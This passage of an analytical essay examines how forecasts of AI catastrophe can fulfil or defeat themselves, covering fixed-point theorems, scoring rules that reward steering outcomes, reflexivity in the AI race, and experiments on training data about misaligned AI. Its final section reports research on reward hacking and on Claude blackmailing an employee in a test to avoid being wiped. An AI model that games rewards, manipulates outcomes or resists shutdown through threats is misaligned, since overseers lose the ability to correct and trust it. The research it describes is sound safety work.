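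The objection is right that individual choices can change abruptly, but R is a probability and can still change smoothly. In the halt example, suppose the forecaster thinks the figure that would make the government act is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%. As the announced risk rises through that range, the chance of a halt rises steadily from 0 to 1. R then falls along a steep line instead of jumping, and it crosses the diagonal at about 49%, which is a correct forecast given what the forecaster knows.

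This rescue depends on how people react, which mathematics can't establish. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a similar complaint about Simon's argument, whose real burden it considers "protosociological" rather than mathematical. The complaint seems fair, since Brouwer proved that a continuous R has a fixed point, but not that the public's reaction is continuous. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, write that the 1954 result has survived several attacks on its logic, but that Richard Henshel and others think continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that it rarely applies. Institutions certainly do use cut-offs; Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. A law that triggered a halt at a published risk of 50% would create the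 kind of jump that leaves no correct forecast. A legislature could avoid this by tightening restrictions gradually as the estimated risk rises.

Sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. At least one condition of Brouwer's theorem must fail in those economies, which counts against assuming that the conditions hold whenever people behave reasonably. Forecasting the probability of a single event is much simpler than forecasting an economy, so the conditions have fewer ways to fail, but nobody has shown that they hold for AI.

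Grunberg was more optimistic in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), arguing that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

Another criticism concerns stability. The philosopher Roger Buck thought a public prediction could be correct provided that the forecaster's successive revisions converged, eventually catching up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake. Their theorem does not involve a series of failed forecasts, because a forecaster who knows R can solve R(p) = p first and publish only once.

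In the smoothed version of the halt example, a correct forecast of about 49% exists, but a forecaster who starts at 48% and revises honestly will not reach it. The forecaster will announce 52%, then 28%, then 70%, then 10%, and will keep alternating between 70% and 10% indefinitely. Treutlein and Hudson, in a post about AI systems that make forecasts, state that revisions starting near a fixed point converge to it if the slope of R there is between −1 and 1. The slope is −0.5 in the first example, where trial and error works, and −6 in this one.

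So Buck was wrong about what the theorem requires, but his concern still matters in practice because real forecasters make mistakes. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 study of farm prices, which often swing because farmers decide what to plant before they know what it will sell for. The price settled down when public forecasts were perfect, but never reached equilibrium when they were imperfect.

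The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows R. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. Otherwise a correct forecast may exist without anyone finding it. If alarm helps but people only half believe the forecaster, and so react half as strongly as before, the function becomes R(p) = 0.8 − 0.25p and the correct forecast rises from 53% to 64%. Two equally honest experts might therefore need to announce different numbers because one is more famous and more readily believed.

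Perdomo shows that a forecaster doesn't need to know R in advance. The forecaster can use existing learning algorithms to publish forecasts, observe what happens, and find a (possibly randomized) forecasting rule whose announcements match the outcomes on average, even if R jumps. But halving the error takes about four times as many observations. The method therefore suits a hospital that makes predictions about thousands of patients. It can't teach a forecaster how the public reacts to predictions of extinction, because extinction can't be observed repeatedly.

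A forecaster who is unsure how the public will react can still average over the possibilities. Suppose you think it equally likely that alarm helps, as in the first example, and that despair harms, as in the second. Your estimate of the risk after you announce p is then the average of the two functions. This average equals p only at 40%, so that is the only forecast you can announce and still believe afterwards. The actual risk would then be 60% if the first function is right and 20% if the second is. Your forecast may therefore be a poor guide to the actual risk, but that is true of any forecast by someone who knows little.

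### Paying forecasters to be accurate

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with scoring rules, and AI developers use similar rules to train models. A common one is the quadratic rule. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and charge the forecaster the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the true probability is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected penalty is

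q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

For any fixed q, this is smallest when p = q. A rule with this property is called strictly proper, and it gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

The argument assumes that the forecast does not affect q. In the third example, moderate alarm helps, extreme alarm causes despair, and the only correct forecast is 36%. A forecaster who announces 36% has an expected penalty of 0.36 × 0.64² + 0.64 × 0.36², or about 0.23. One who announces 100% raises the real risk to 90%, so the penalty is 0 with 90% probability and 1 otherwise, which gives an expected penalty of 0.10. The false declaration that catastrophe is certain therefore gets the better score, even though it makes catastrophe far more likely.

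The quadratic rule isn't unusual in this respect. Under the logarithmic rule, which developers use as a training loss for large language models, a false claim of certainty carries an infinite penalty. In the third example, the best announcement under this rule is about 98%, which leaves a real risk of about 87%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions with a single fixed point (a forecast that is accurate once published) for which some other forecast scores better than the fixed point. They also prove that for a randomly chosen smooth reaction function, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. This is because the forecaster can improve its score both by matching the probability and by making the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

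The errors can be large even when the forecaster has little influence. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic rule, Oesterheld and colleagues derive a limit on the error that depends on the slope of R. If ten extra points of announced risk add two points of real risk, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to ten points. When they simulated questions with five possible answers, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, where the maximum distance is about 1.41. These were toy models, so the figures mainly show that the problem remains when influence is modest.

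Steering the outcome can also be benign. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the only fixed point is 80%, but under some scoring rules a forecast near 0% scores better because it is almost accurate and makes the outcome more predictable. If the event were a catastrophe, a forecaster who wanted only a good score would also make it unlikely. In an example from Perdomo, the forecasts that match the outcomes on average are all close to 50% and have the worst possible squared error. Announcing 0% or 100% makes the outcome 99% certain one way or the other and earns the best score, which is the same in both cases.

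Scoring rules are unlikely to explain what people now say about AI, since no tournament could pay out after human extinction. Oesterheld and colleagues are more concerned with future AI systems built to answer questions, because training could reward them for making the world predictable. They show that for yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the probability that results from making it. But such a rule might put millions of dollars at stake for forecasts near two-thirds and only a few cents for forecasts near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the forecast and the resulting probabilities close for every reaction function, meaning every way the probabilities could depend on the forecast.

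A more promising remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. At each step, the forecaster treats the current probability as given, reports it, and observes the report's effect. Treutlein and Hudson show that a forecaster who works this way can settle only at fixed points. A prediction market in which no trader has much influence also ends up close to one. Neither method ensures that the fixed point is a good one. In the despair example, an honest system that first guesses 70% will end up correctly reporting a 95% risk of catastrophe, but the same system would have ended at 20% if it had first guessed 50%.

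### What an honest forecaster can say

If there is only one fixed point and the forecaster knows it, they can apparently be honest just by announcing it, which means 53% in the first example and 36% in the third. The safest announcements are higher. Announcing 100% in the first example would cut the real risk to 30%, and announcing 60% in the third would cut it to 20%, so a forecaster who cares about survival has a reason to exaggerate.

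Exaggeration helps only while people believe it. If they discover that the forecaster inflates the numbers and react half as strongly, announcing 100% in the first example leaves a risk of 55% instead of 30%, which is worse than the honest forecast achieved when people trusted it. They may also stop trusting experts who never exaggerated. Exaggeration might still be worth it if an expert needs to be believed only once, but the expert would be lying rather than forecasting.

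When each of several forecasts would be correct if announced, a forecaster can choose the safest one without lying. In the despair example, announcing 20% is truthful, so a forecaster who announces 95% can't claim that accuracy required it. It is still uncomfortable for a forecaster to know that either number would be correct if announced and mention only one. Someone who hears "20%" may think it measures how safe AI is, when it depends on thousands of people continuing to do difficult work.

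Keeping quiet doesn't avoid the problem either, because people form their own expectations and the forecaster may still act on the private prediction. Grunberg distinguished the public's reaction to a published prediction from its reaction to the behavior of someone acting on a private one. A foundation that privately expects catastrophe and stops funding safety research makes catastrophe more likely even if it publishes nothing.

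A forecaster could instead predict what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have AI systems predict worlds that their answers cannot influence. Publishing such a forecast can't make it false, because it describes a world where it wasn't published. But its readers live in a world where it was, so they would have to work out how much publication changes the outcome.

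A forecast that gives the risk for each possible response is usually more helpful. In the despair example, the forecaster can announce that the risk is 20% if people keep working and 95% if they give up, and both figures are true however the audience reacts. The same method works in the halt example, where no single number could be correct. A forecast of "10% with a halt and 70% without one" is true whether or not the government orders the halt. It also gives the government the information it needs to decide, which a single number doesn't.

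Only one of the conditions in a pair of conditional forecasts will come about, so nobody can check the other forecast directly, and a forecaster who wants a halt could overstate the risk of continuing. Oesterheld and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary scoring rules can reward experts for misleading a decision-maker who acts on such forecasts. Some researchers suggest that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but few people would want a government to do this with human survival at stake. The condition also has to be specific, because "if people keep working" could mean at today's pace or ten times as hard, and the risk may be very different in the two cases.

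Someone who believes that control is lost can also make a conditional prediction, saying that the risk is 97% if everyone keeps working and 97% if everyone gives up. The truth of this statement doesn't depend on how the audience responds, and critics can see that they should dispute the first figure.

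## Soros's reflexivity and the belief that an AI race is unavoidable

Grunberg and Modigliani imagined one forecaster who publishes one number, but many people form beliefs about AI at once. Investors, engineers and ministers act on their views about where AI is heading. Their actions change its direction, and they revise their views when they see the results. The financier George Soros calls this two-way influence reflexivity. He developed the idea after reading the philosopher Karl Popper as a student, and later used it to trade in financial markets.

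### "It is raining" and "I love you"

Soros begins a 2013 essay with two propositions. The first, fallibility, is that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly. They can know individual facts, but their overall view will be biased, inconsistent or both. The second is that these imperfect views influence the situation, because people act on them.

Thinking has two functions. In the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, and causation runs from the world to the mind. In the manipulative function, they try to change the world to suit themselves, and causation runs from the mind to the world. An investor uses the cognitive function when studying a chipmaker's accounts and the manipulative function when buying its shares.

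People normally test an opinion against the facts. When both functions operate at once, the opinion may have helped to produce the facts, so they are no longer an independent test. Soros contrasts the statement "It is raining", which is true or false whatever anyone believes, with "I love you", which affects the person who hears it. That person's response may change the speaker's feelings, and so change whether the statement is true.

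Whether powerful AI arrives by 2030 depends partly on technical facts that predictions don't change, and partly on how much effort people make, which depends on what they expect. If such a system arrives in 2029, everyone will know that people could build it, but not whether they would have built it by then if nobody had believed the prediction.

### Booms, busts and settled values

Soros distinguishes negative feedback, which brings people's views closer to reality and reality closer to their views, from positive feedback, which drives the two apart while strengthening the current trend. A bubble needs a real trend and a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that property values do not depend on how freely banks lend. Easier loans push up prices, fewer borrowers default, and banks conclude that they can safely lend more.

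At first few people notice the trend. Once more people do, their expectations accelerate it. A setback may test their confidence, and if the trend survives, both the trend and the misconception grow stronger. Eventually expectations are so far from reality that people recognize the mistake, though many carry on for a while out of inertia. Soros quotes Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said before the 2008 crash, "We're still dancing." Then the trend reverses and prices fall, usually much faster than they rose, until pessimism goes too far and they partly recover. Negative feedback can cut the process short at any stage.

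Soros accepts that negative feedback could lead to a fixed point, but he considers this an extreme case that real markets seldom reach. He expects markets to keep moving, and he doesn't think anyone can calculate where they will go.

Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, explains more exactly why things might not settle. A thermostat has a goal, reads the temperature and turns the heating on or off, so it has simple versions of both functions. Beinhocker doesn't count it as reflexive, because he also requires that participants can revise their own picture of how the world works and that the system is complex, with many different participants and feedback that isn't proportional. When people revise their picture, they also change the reaction function R, so a forecaster who correctly solved R(p) = p in March could have the wrong function by June.

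Even an unchanging rule may never settle. Beinhocker mentions a well-known one, the logistic map:

xₜ₊₁ = cxₜ − cxₜ²

When c is more than 1, the logistic map has a fixed point at x = 1 − 1/c. If c is 2.5, almost any starting value between 0 and 1 leads to the fixed point, 0.6. If c is 3.2, the fixed point is about 0.69, but x ends up alternating between roughly 0.51 and 0.80. If c is 3.9, x jumps erratically, and a tiny change in the starting value soon produces a very different path.

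### Is there anything new in it?

*Reflexivity unpacked* (2014) breaks Soros's theory into parts, such as self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty, that other scholars had already analysed well. It also faults Soros for largely ignoring the stories that people in a market share. When too many of them think alike, too few notice that something is wrong. This criticism is useful for AI because the belief in an unavoidable race is such a story.

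Soros doesn't claim to have discovered reflexivity, and he names Merton, Popper and Keynes among those who recognized it earlier. He says critics who accuse him of stating the obvious are right "only up to a point", because economists had worked hard to exclude the obvious from their theories. That is a decent reply to economists who assume perfect knowledge, but it is less helpful to readers who already know Merton's work and want to see what Soros adds.

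In *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, a sympathetic account, Davis (2013) notes that positive feedback from action to knowledge is what Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Davis also points to a kind of feedback that economists discuss less often, in which people learn about their own motives by acting, and the motives change. Someone might found an AI company to make the technology safe and discover three years later that they mainly want to win.

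The theory is also hard to refute, since it allows a boom to continue, stop or reverse. Soros admits that by Popper's standards his interpretation of markets is "pseudo-scientific", and he offers his record as an investor as support. That record shows that he was good at trading, but it doesn't establish that the theory is correct. For the AI race, reflexivity is best used as a guide to where feedback might occur, with separate evidence for each step.

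### How belief in a race could speed up AI

The proposed loop starts with the belief that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does. Companies and governments therefore spend more and hurry. AI then improves sooner, which seems to confirm the belief.

As in a property boom, there is a real trend, because AI has improved as developers have spent more on it. The misconception would be the belief that AI would have improved just as quickly without the money. Faster progress confirms that powerful AI is coming, but not that it will come whatever anyone does.

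Soros describes a similar mechanism among investors in the stock market, where a company can raise its earnings per share, at least for a while, by issuing new shares at inflated prices. An AI company that investors value highly can likewise raise money cheaply, buy more computing power and train a better model, which helps to justify the valuation.

Total investment depends heavily on the strength of the loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would attract $100 billion without any feedback, and that each dollar invested produces enough progress to attract another 50 cents. The total is 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, or $200 billion, half of it due to the loop. If each dollar attracts another 90 cents, the total is $1 trillion. If it attracts a dollar or more, investment grows until chips, electricity or investors' confidence runs out. Nobody seems to have measured how much further investment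 each dollar attracts in AI.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published an essay urging a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. But an investor who merely expected AI to be profitable might buy the same shares, so the fund is weak evidence that belief in a race drives much investment.

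Inside AI labs, the usual argument is that if a careful company pauses, a reckless one will take the lead. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described this reasoning in TIME in 2023. The companies' history gives it some support. In the newsletter *AI #2*, published the same year, Zvi describes OpenAI as a company Elon Musk founded to compete with Google, and reports that Musk was planning another to compete with OpenAI. By then, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace had left to start Anthropic. Each new company may have had good reasons, but it also gave the others another rival to worry about.

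Looking unbeatable can have the opposite effect, because a rival who thinks the race is already lost may stay out of it. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes, Sam Altman described a step that "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

Governments' responses to talk of a race are easier to document. In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American officials and defence companies took notice. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing led American politicians to sacrifice domestic regulation. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The loop is most dangerous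 here, because an official is accepting a less controllable system on the grounds that someone else would otherwise get there first.

### Is China racing?

A reflexive loop between two countries requires each to respond to the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

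Transformer's article gives some of the evidence, though it isn't independent confirmation because it draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's main plan for using AI across its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state effort would need. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI.

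Others treat the race as real. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is compatible with the first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

Even if the superpower race began as a fiction, it could become real. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that Chinese leaders also hear speeches meant for Washington, and Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. In a small sign of this, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who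 were arguing for safety measures. The complaint shows how the feedback could work, though not that Beijing changed course.

### When expecting a race makes it sensible to race

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses simple games to ask whether racing makes sense even for a selfish country. Building AI costs one unit, and a country that builds alone takes ten units from its rival. If AI is safe, each country does better by building whatever the other does, which is a classic arms race. Now suppose that if either country builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose ten units in a catastrophe. The average payoffs to your country become:

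| | The rival doesn't build | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 | −6 |
| You don't build | 0 | −10 |

Your best choice is now to do what your rival does. If q is the chance that the rival builds, building gives you −1 − 5q on average and not building gives you −10q, so building is better once q exceeds 20%. Two countries that would both prefer that nobody built AI could therefore end up building it because each thought the other was more than 20% likely to do so, much like Merton's two governments that think war is "inevitable".

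With these payoffs, a country should build regardless of its rival if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. In between, the best choice depends on what the country expects its rival to do. Grace made up the payoffs to show the structure of the game, so the thresholds aren't estimates for real AI. But they do show that a prophecy of an unavoidable race can fulfil itself among sensible players only if the danger is neither too small nor too great.

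Real players may misjudge the game. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares AI developers to cities that each rush to haul in a wooden horse before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The fact that they are racing doesn't show that winning is in their interest. If they assume it is, they may also assume that nobody could persuade their rivals to stop, and so never try.

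Even when a rival is racing, it isn't always wise to race. In another of Grace's models, the rival spends everything on speed, and half the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival's system too. If an unaligned system has a 7% chance of causing doom, and given some further assumptions about who would use AI well, your best response is still to spend everything on safety, because although you will lose the race, the winning system will be safer.

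### Technologies that people held back

A broader version of the futility claim is that people eventually build any valuable technology. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a post titled "The future of AI is already written". Drago summarizes its message in *Technocalvinism* as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them", and replies that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

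Grace lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. Countries barely pursue human cloning, apparently without any explicit agreement. These examples are Grace's guesses rather than a systematic survey, and AI may be harder to hold back because it makes money at every step. But the examples are evidence against the idea that economic value alone makes a technology unstoppable.

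They don't show that anyone can hold AI back forever. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk too often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. A ten-year delay could be very valuable if safety researchers used it well, so the claim that someone will build it eventually doesn't imply that nothing we do matters.

### Did warnings of doom attract the builders?

Some people who hear that AI could destroy humanity may take more interest in its power than in the warning. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

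Altman knew at first hand why OpenAI began, but Yudkowsky had publicly attacked him two months earlier, and Altman may have given him credit partly to annoy him. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focused on global catastrophic risks, gave OpenAI $30 million. That grant is firmer evidence than Altman's account that people worried about AI helped to build it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extends the charge to governments in his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who proclaimed AGI imminent gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. When Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that act without human supervision, Hegseth turned to Altman instead. Marcus attributes Hegseth's aggressiveness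 "perhaps in part" to the hype.

Part of this argument is weaker now, because Marcus thought the warnings exaggerated an unreliable technology, and AI has since become far more capable. The rest doesn't depend on the warnings being exaggerated, since an accurate warning about a powerful weapon could interest a defence secretary even more.

One objection is that ordinary commercial incentives would have been enough to start an AI race. Companies will pay for software that writes, programs and answers questions, and Google was developing AI before OpenAI existed. Armed forces were also encouraged by other things, including China's 2017 AI plan and military contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI, which urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI and won large contracts from it.

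This makes it likely that someone would have built powerful AI without Yudkowsky. It doesn't show that they would have built it as soon, and Altman's claim was about speed. Valuable inventions can go undeveloped for a surprisingly long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but Grace recounts that nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A few early enthusiasts could similarly have sped up the development of AGI, and some of them may have become interested because of the warnings. The warnings probably had much less influence once investors had seen from ChatGPT that there were customers.

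Dates also help separate the effects of the danger claim from those of the futility claim. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded before Yudkowsky's 2022 declaration, so it cannot have led to their founding, though his earlier warnings may have.

### Speakers who profit from seeming unavoidable

Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, observes that some people who speak publicly about the dangers of AI are genuinely alarmed and others hope for business revenue. A financial interest can make a claim weaker evidence without making it false. The claim's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

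Suppose you think there is an even chance that an AI race is unavoidable. A chip seller would say so with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false, because the message sells chips either way. Hearing it should raise your estimate only from 50% to 53%. If a researcher with nothing to gain would say it with 60% probability if it were true and 10% if it were false, hearing it from the researcher should raise your estimate to 86%. (The numbers are invented, and real speakers don't come with such labels.)

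When companies lobby, they seem to argue that the AI race requires whatever policies suit them. This gives some reason to discount what they say about the race, though each may be sincere. Anthropic has argued that competition with China calls for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Transformer reported that OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal.

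People without shares in AI companies can have interests too. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* notes that technological prophets collect lecture fees and book contracts, and some prophets of doom presumably do as well. Transformer's article lists Open Philanthropy among the groups that seem to have shaped American policy on China, and Transformer discloses that this organization, now renamed, is its main funder.

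Speakers can still influence people who discount what they say. A minister who thinks the chip seller is exaggerating still has to consider whether a foreign government believes the seller. In Grace's game, even a modest suspicion that the rival will build can make building the better choice.

Another reason to treat AI companies differently is that they have power over the outcome. A professor who says that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does is making a forecast, but the head of a leading AI company who says so is partly stating what the company intends to do. Listeners can reasonably ask under what conditions the company would stop. The question isn't purely rhetorical, since some executives have supported a slowdown in 2026.

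## Whether predictions of uncontrollable AI shape the systems trained on them

A prediction of AI catastrophe might also change AI systems. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes many predictions that AI will deceive people, resist shutdown and escape control. If models learn from this text how an AI behaves, the predictions could help bring about what they describe, even if nobody despairs.

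### How the idea is supposed to work

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in an enormous amount of text. It can then continue almost any document in almost any voice. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for responses they prefer.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout (2025), set out the worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. It runs roughly as follows:

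1. People publish stories, research and forecasts in which AI systems turn against their makers.
2. Developers include this text in pretraining, and the model learns that AI systems typically behave this way.
3. Later training teaches the model to act as a well-behaved AI assistant in the situations it covers.
4. In a situation it doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining.
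5. The model misbehaves, which seems to prove the forecasts right.

A model could learn that people expect AI to be deceptive without becoming deceptive itself, but descriptions of AI in training data can affect a model's behaviour. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions a model trained on statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German.

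### The experiments

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examines whether training a model on descriptions of reward hacking changes how often it does it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the test that checks a program. The researchers generated one set of documents describing Anthropic's model Claude as a habitual reward hacker and another describing it as one that never does this. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. Training on the first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models did not reward hack more after training on the first set, and the researchers don't know why.

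Realistic later training removed most of the harm. Attempts to tamper with tests fell to about zero, and only slight increases in milder reward hacking remained. But Hu and colleagues then took models that focused very little on reward after later training and put them in a toy environment that encouraged cheating. The models that had earlier trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude became much more focused on reward than the others. So training on such documents might leave a tendency that appears only when something encourages it.

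That experiment started with models that had already been pretrained. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining*, varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out nearly everything about AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems chose the misaligned action, and in the other's they chose the aligned one. In other versions, the researchers added synthetic documents only near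 the end of training.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers generated synthetic documents about the scenarios in these. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to unfamiliar cases.

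Each pair of figures in this table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions, then on the textbook questions.

| Text about AI | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 / 40 | 35 / 29 |
| Nearly all removed | 31 / 22 | 31 / 25 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 / 40 | 27 / 19 |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74 / 68 | 46 / 39 |
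| Aligned AI added throughout | 9 / 6 | 13 / 10 |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 1 / 1 | 15 / 13 |

Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect that survived later training, including on questions the text didn't cover. Adding text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made the model slightly worse at first, but after later training it behaved better than a model pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, gloomy predictions could be self-defeating in this setting. Adding the same kind of text at the end, however, made the model much worse, and it stayed worse.

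The most relevant comparison for real predictions is between models trained on ordinary web text and models trained on text that hardly mentions AI, because neither set of text includes invented documents. The difference on the article questions was 14 percentage points before later training and between 4 and 10 points afterwards, depending on the instructions given with the question. So ordinary talk about AI seems to have made these models somewhat worse, but later training removed a good part of the effect.

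These numbers are easy to overinterpret. A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned one half the time, so 45% looks more like random guessing than a preference for misaligned answers. Choosing between two written options is also very different from sabotaging a company. The researchers trained only one model for each condition because each cost about $35,000, and they left out the reinforcement learning on checkable problems that leading developers now use heavily.

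Other evidence on pretraining is thinner. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly much more widely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied it in a small artificial world, where each behaviour had two variants and later training taught the models the first. When models had seen more of the second variant in pretraining, a lapse induced after the later training spread further to other tasks, with the measure of spread rising from about 0.20 to 0.37. Repeating this in natural language would be prohibitively expensive. Tice and colleagues looked for the reverse effect, but adding text about aligned AI gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

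### Anthropic's explanation of Claude's blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, after learning from emails that a company was about to wipe it and that the employee in charge was having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in later training. Anthropic had trained Claude to be harmless mostly in ordinary chats, not in tasks where it used tools and acted by itself. They think Claude therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. This explanation fits the results of a related test about sabotaging research, in which the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

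The researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues say the model "most likely" learned its bad expectations from science fiction. Anthropic was more definite on X, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

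The research does not establish that frightening text about AI caused the model's blackmail. Training on good stories improved the model, but that doesn't mean the frightening text caused the problem. To test the claim properly, Anthropic would have to remove that text, repeat pretraining and see whether the blackmail stopped. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, although the company did admit that its own later training hadn't helped.

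### Would a declaration of lost control have this effect?

A 6,000-word essay is about 8,000 tokens. The smallest batch of text about misaligned AI that Tice and colleagues added was about 500 million tokens, equivalent to about 62,500 such essays. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, equivalent to more than 7,000 essays all making much the same point about one named model. People copy and quote a famous declaration, but developers usually try to remove duplicates from training data.

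*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean" of training data. The group wrote the catastrophe scenario *AI 2027* and has an obvious interest in thinking so, but the size of the training data supports the claim. Turner agrees that pessimists who censored themselves would make no real difference among trillions of tokens.

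The AI Futures Project also argues that later training matters far more than pretraining. Its example is Claude, which seems to care more about animal rights than most people who write on the internet. The results for ordinary web text partly support this argument, but those for text about aligned AI count against it, because a gap of more than 20 points on the article questions remained after identical later training.

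The experiments also tested only part of what a declaration says. Their documents described what AI systems do, which corresponds to the claim that AI is dangerous. None of the experiments tested whether it matters if a text adds that nobody can stop these systems. This second claim distinguishes a declaration from a thriller or a conditional warning that a superintelligence would deceive its makers, both of which give a model much the same description of AI.

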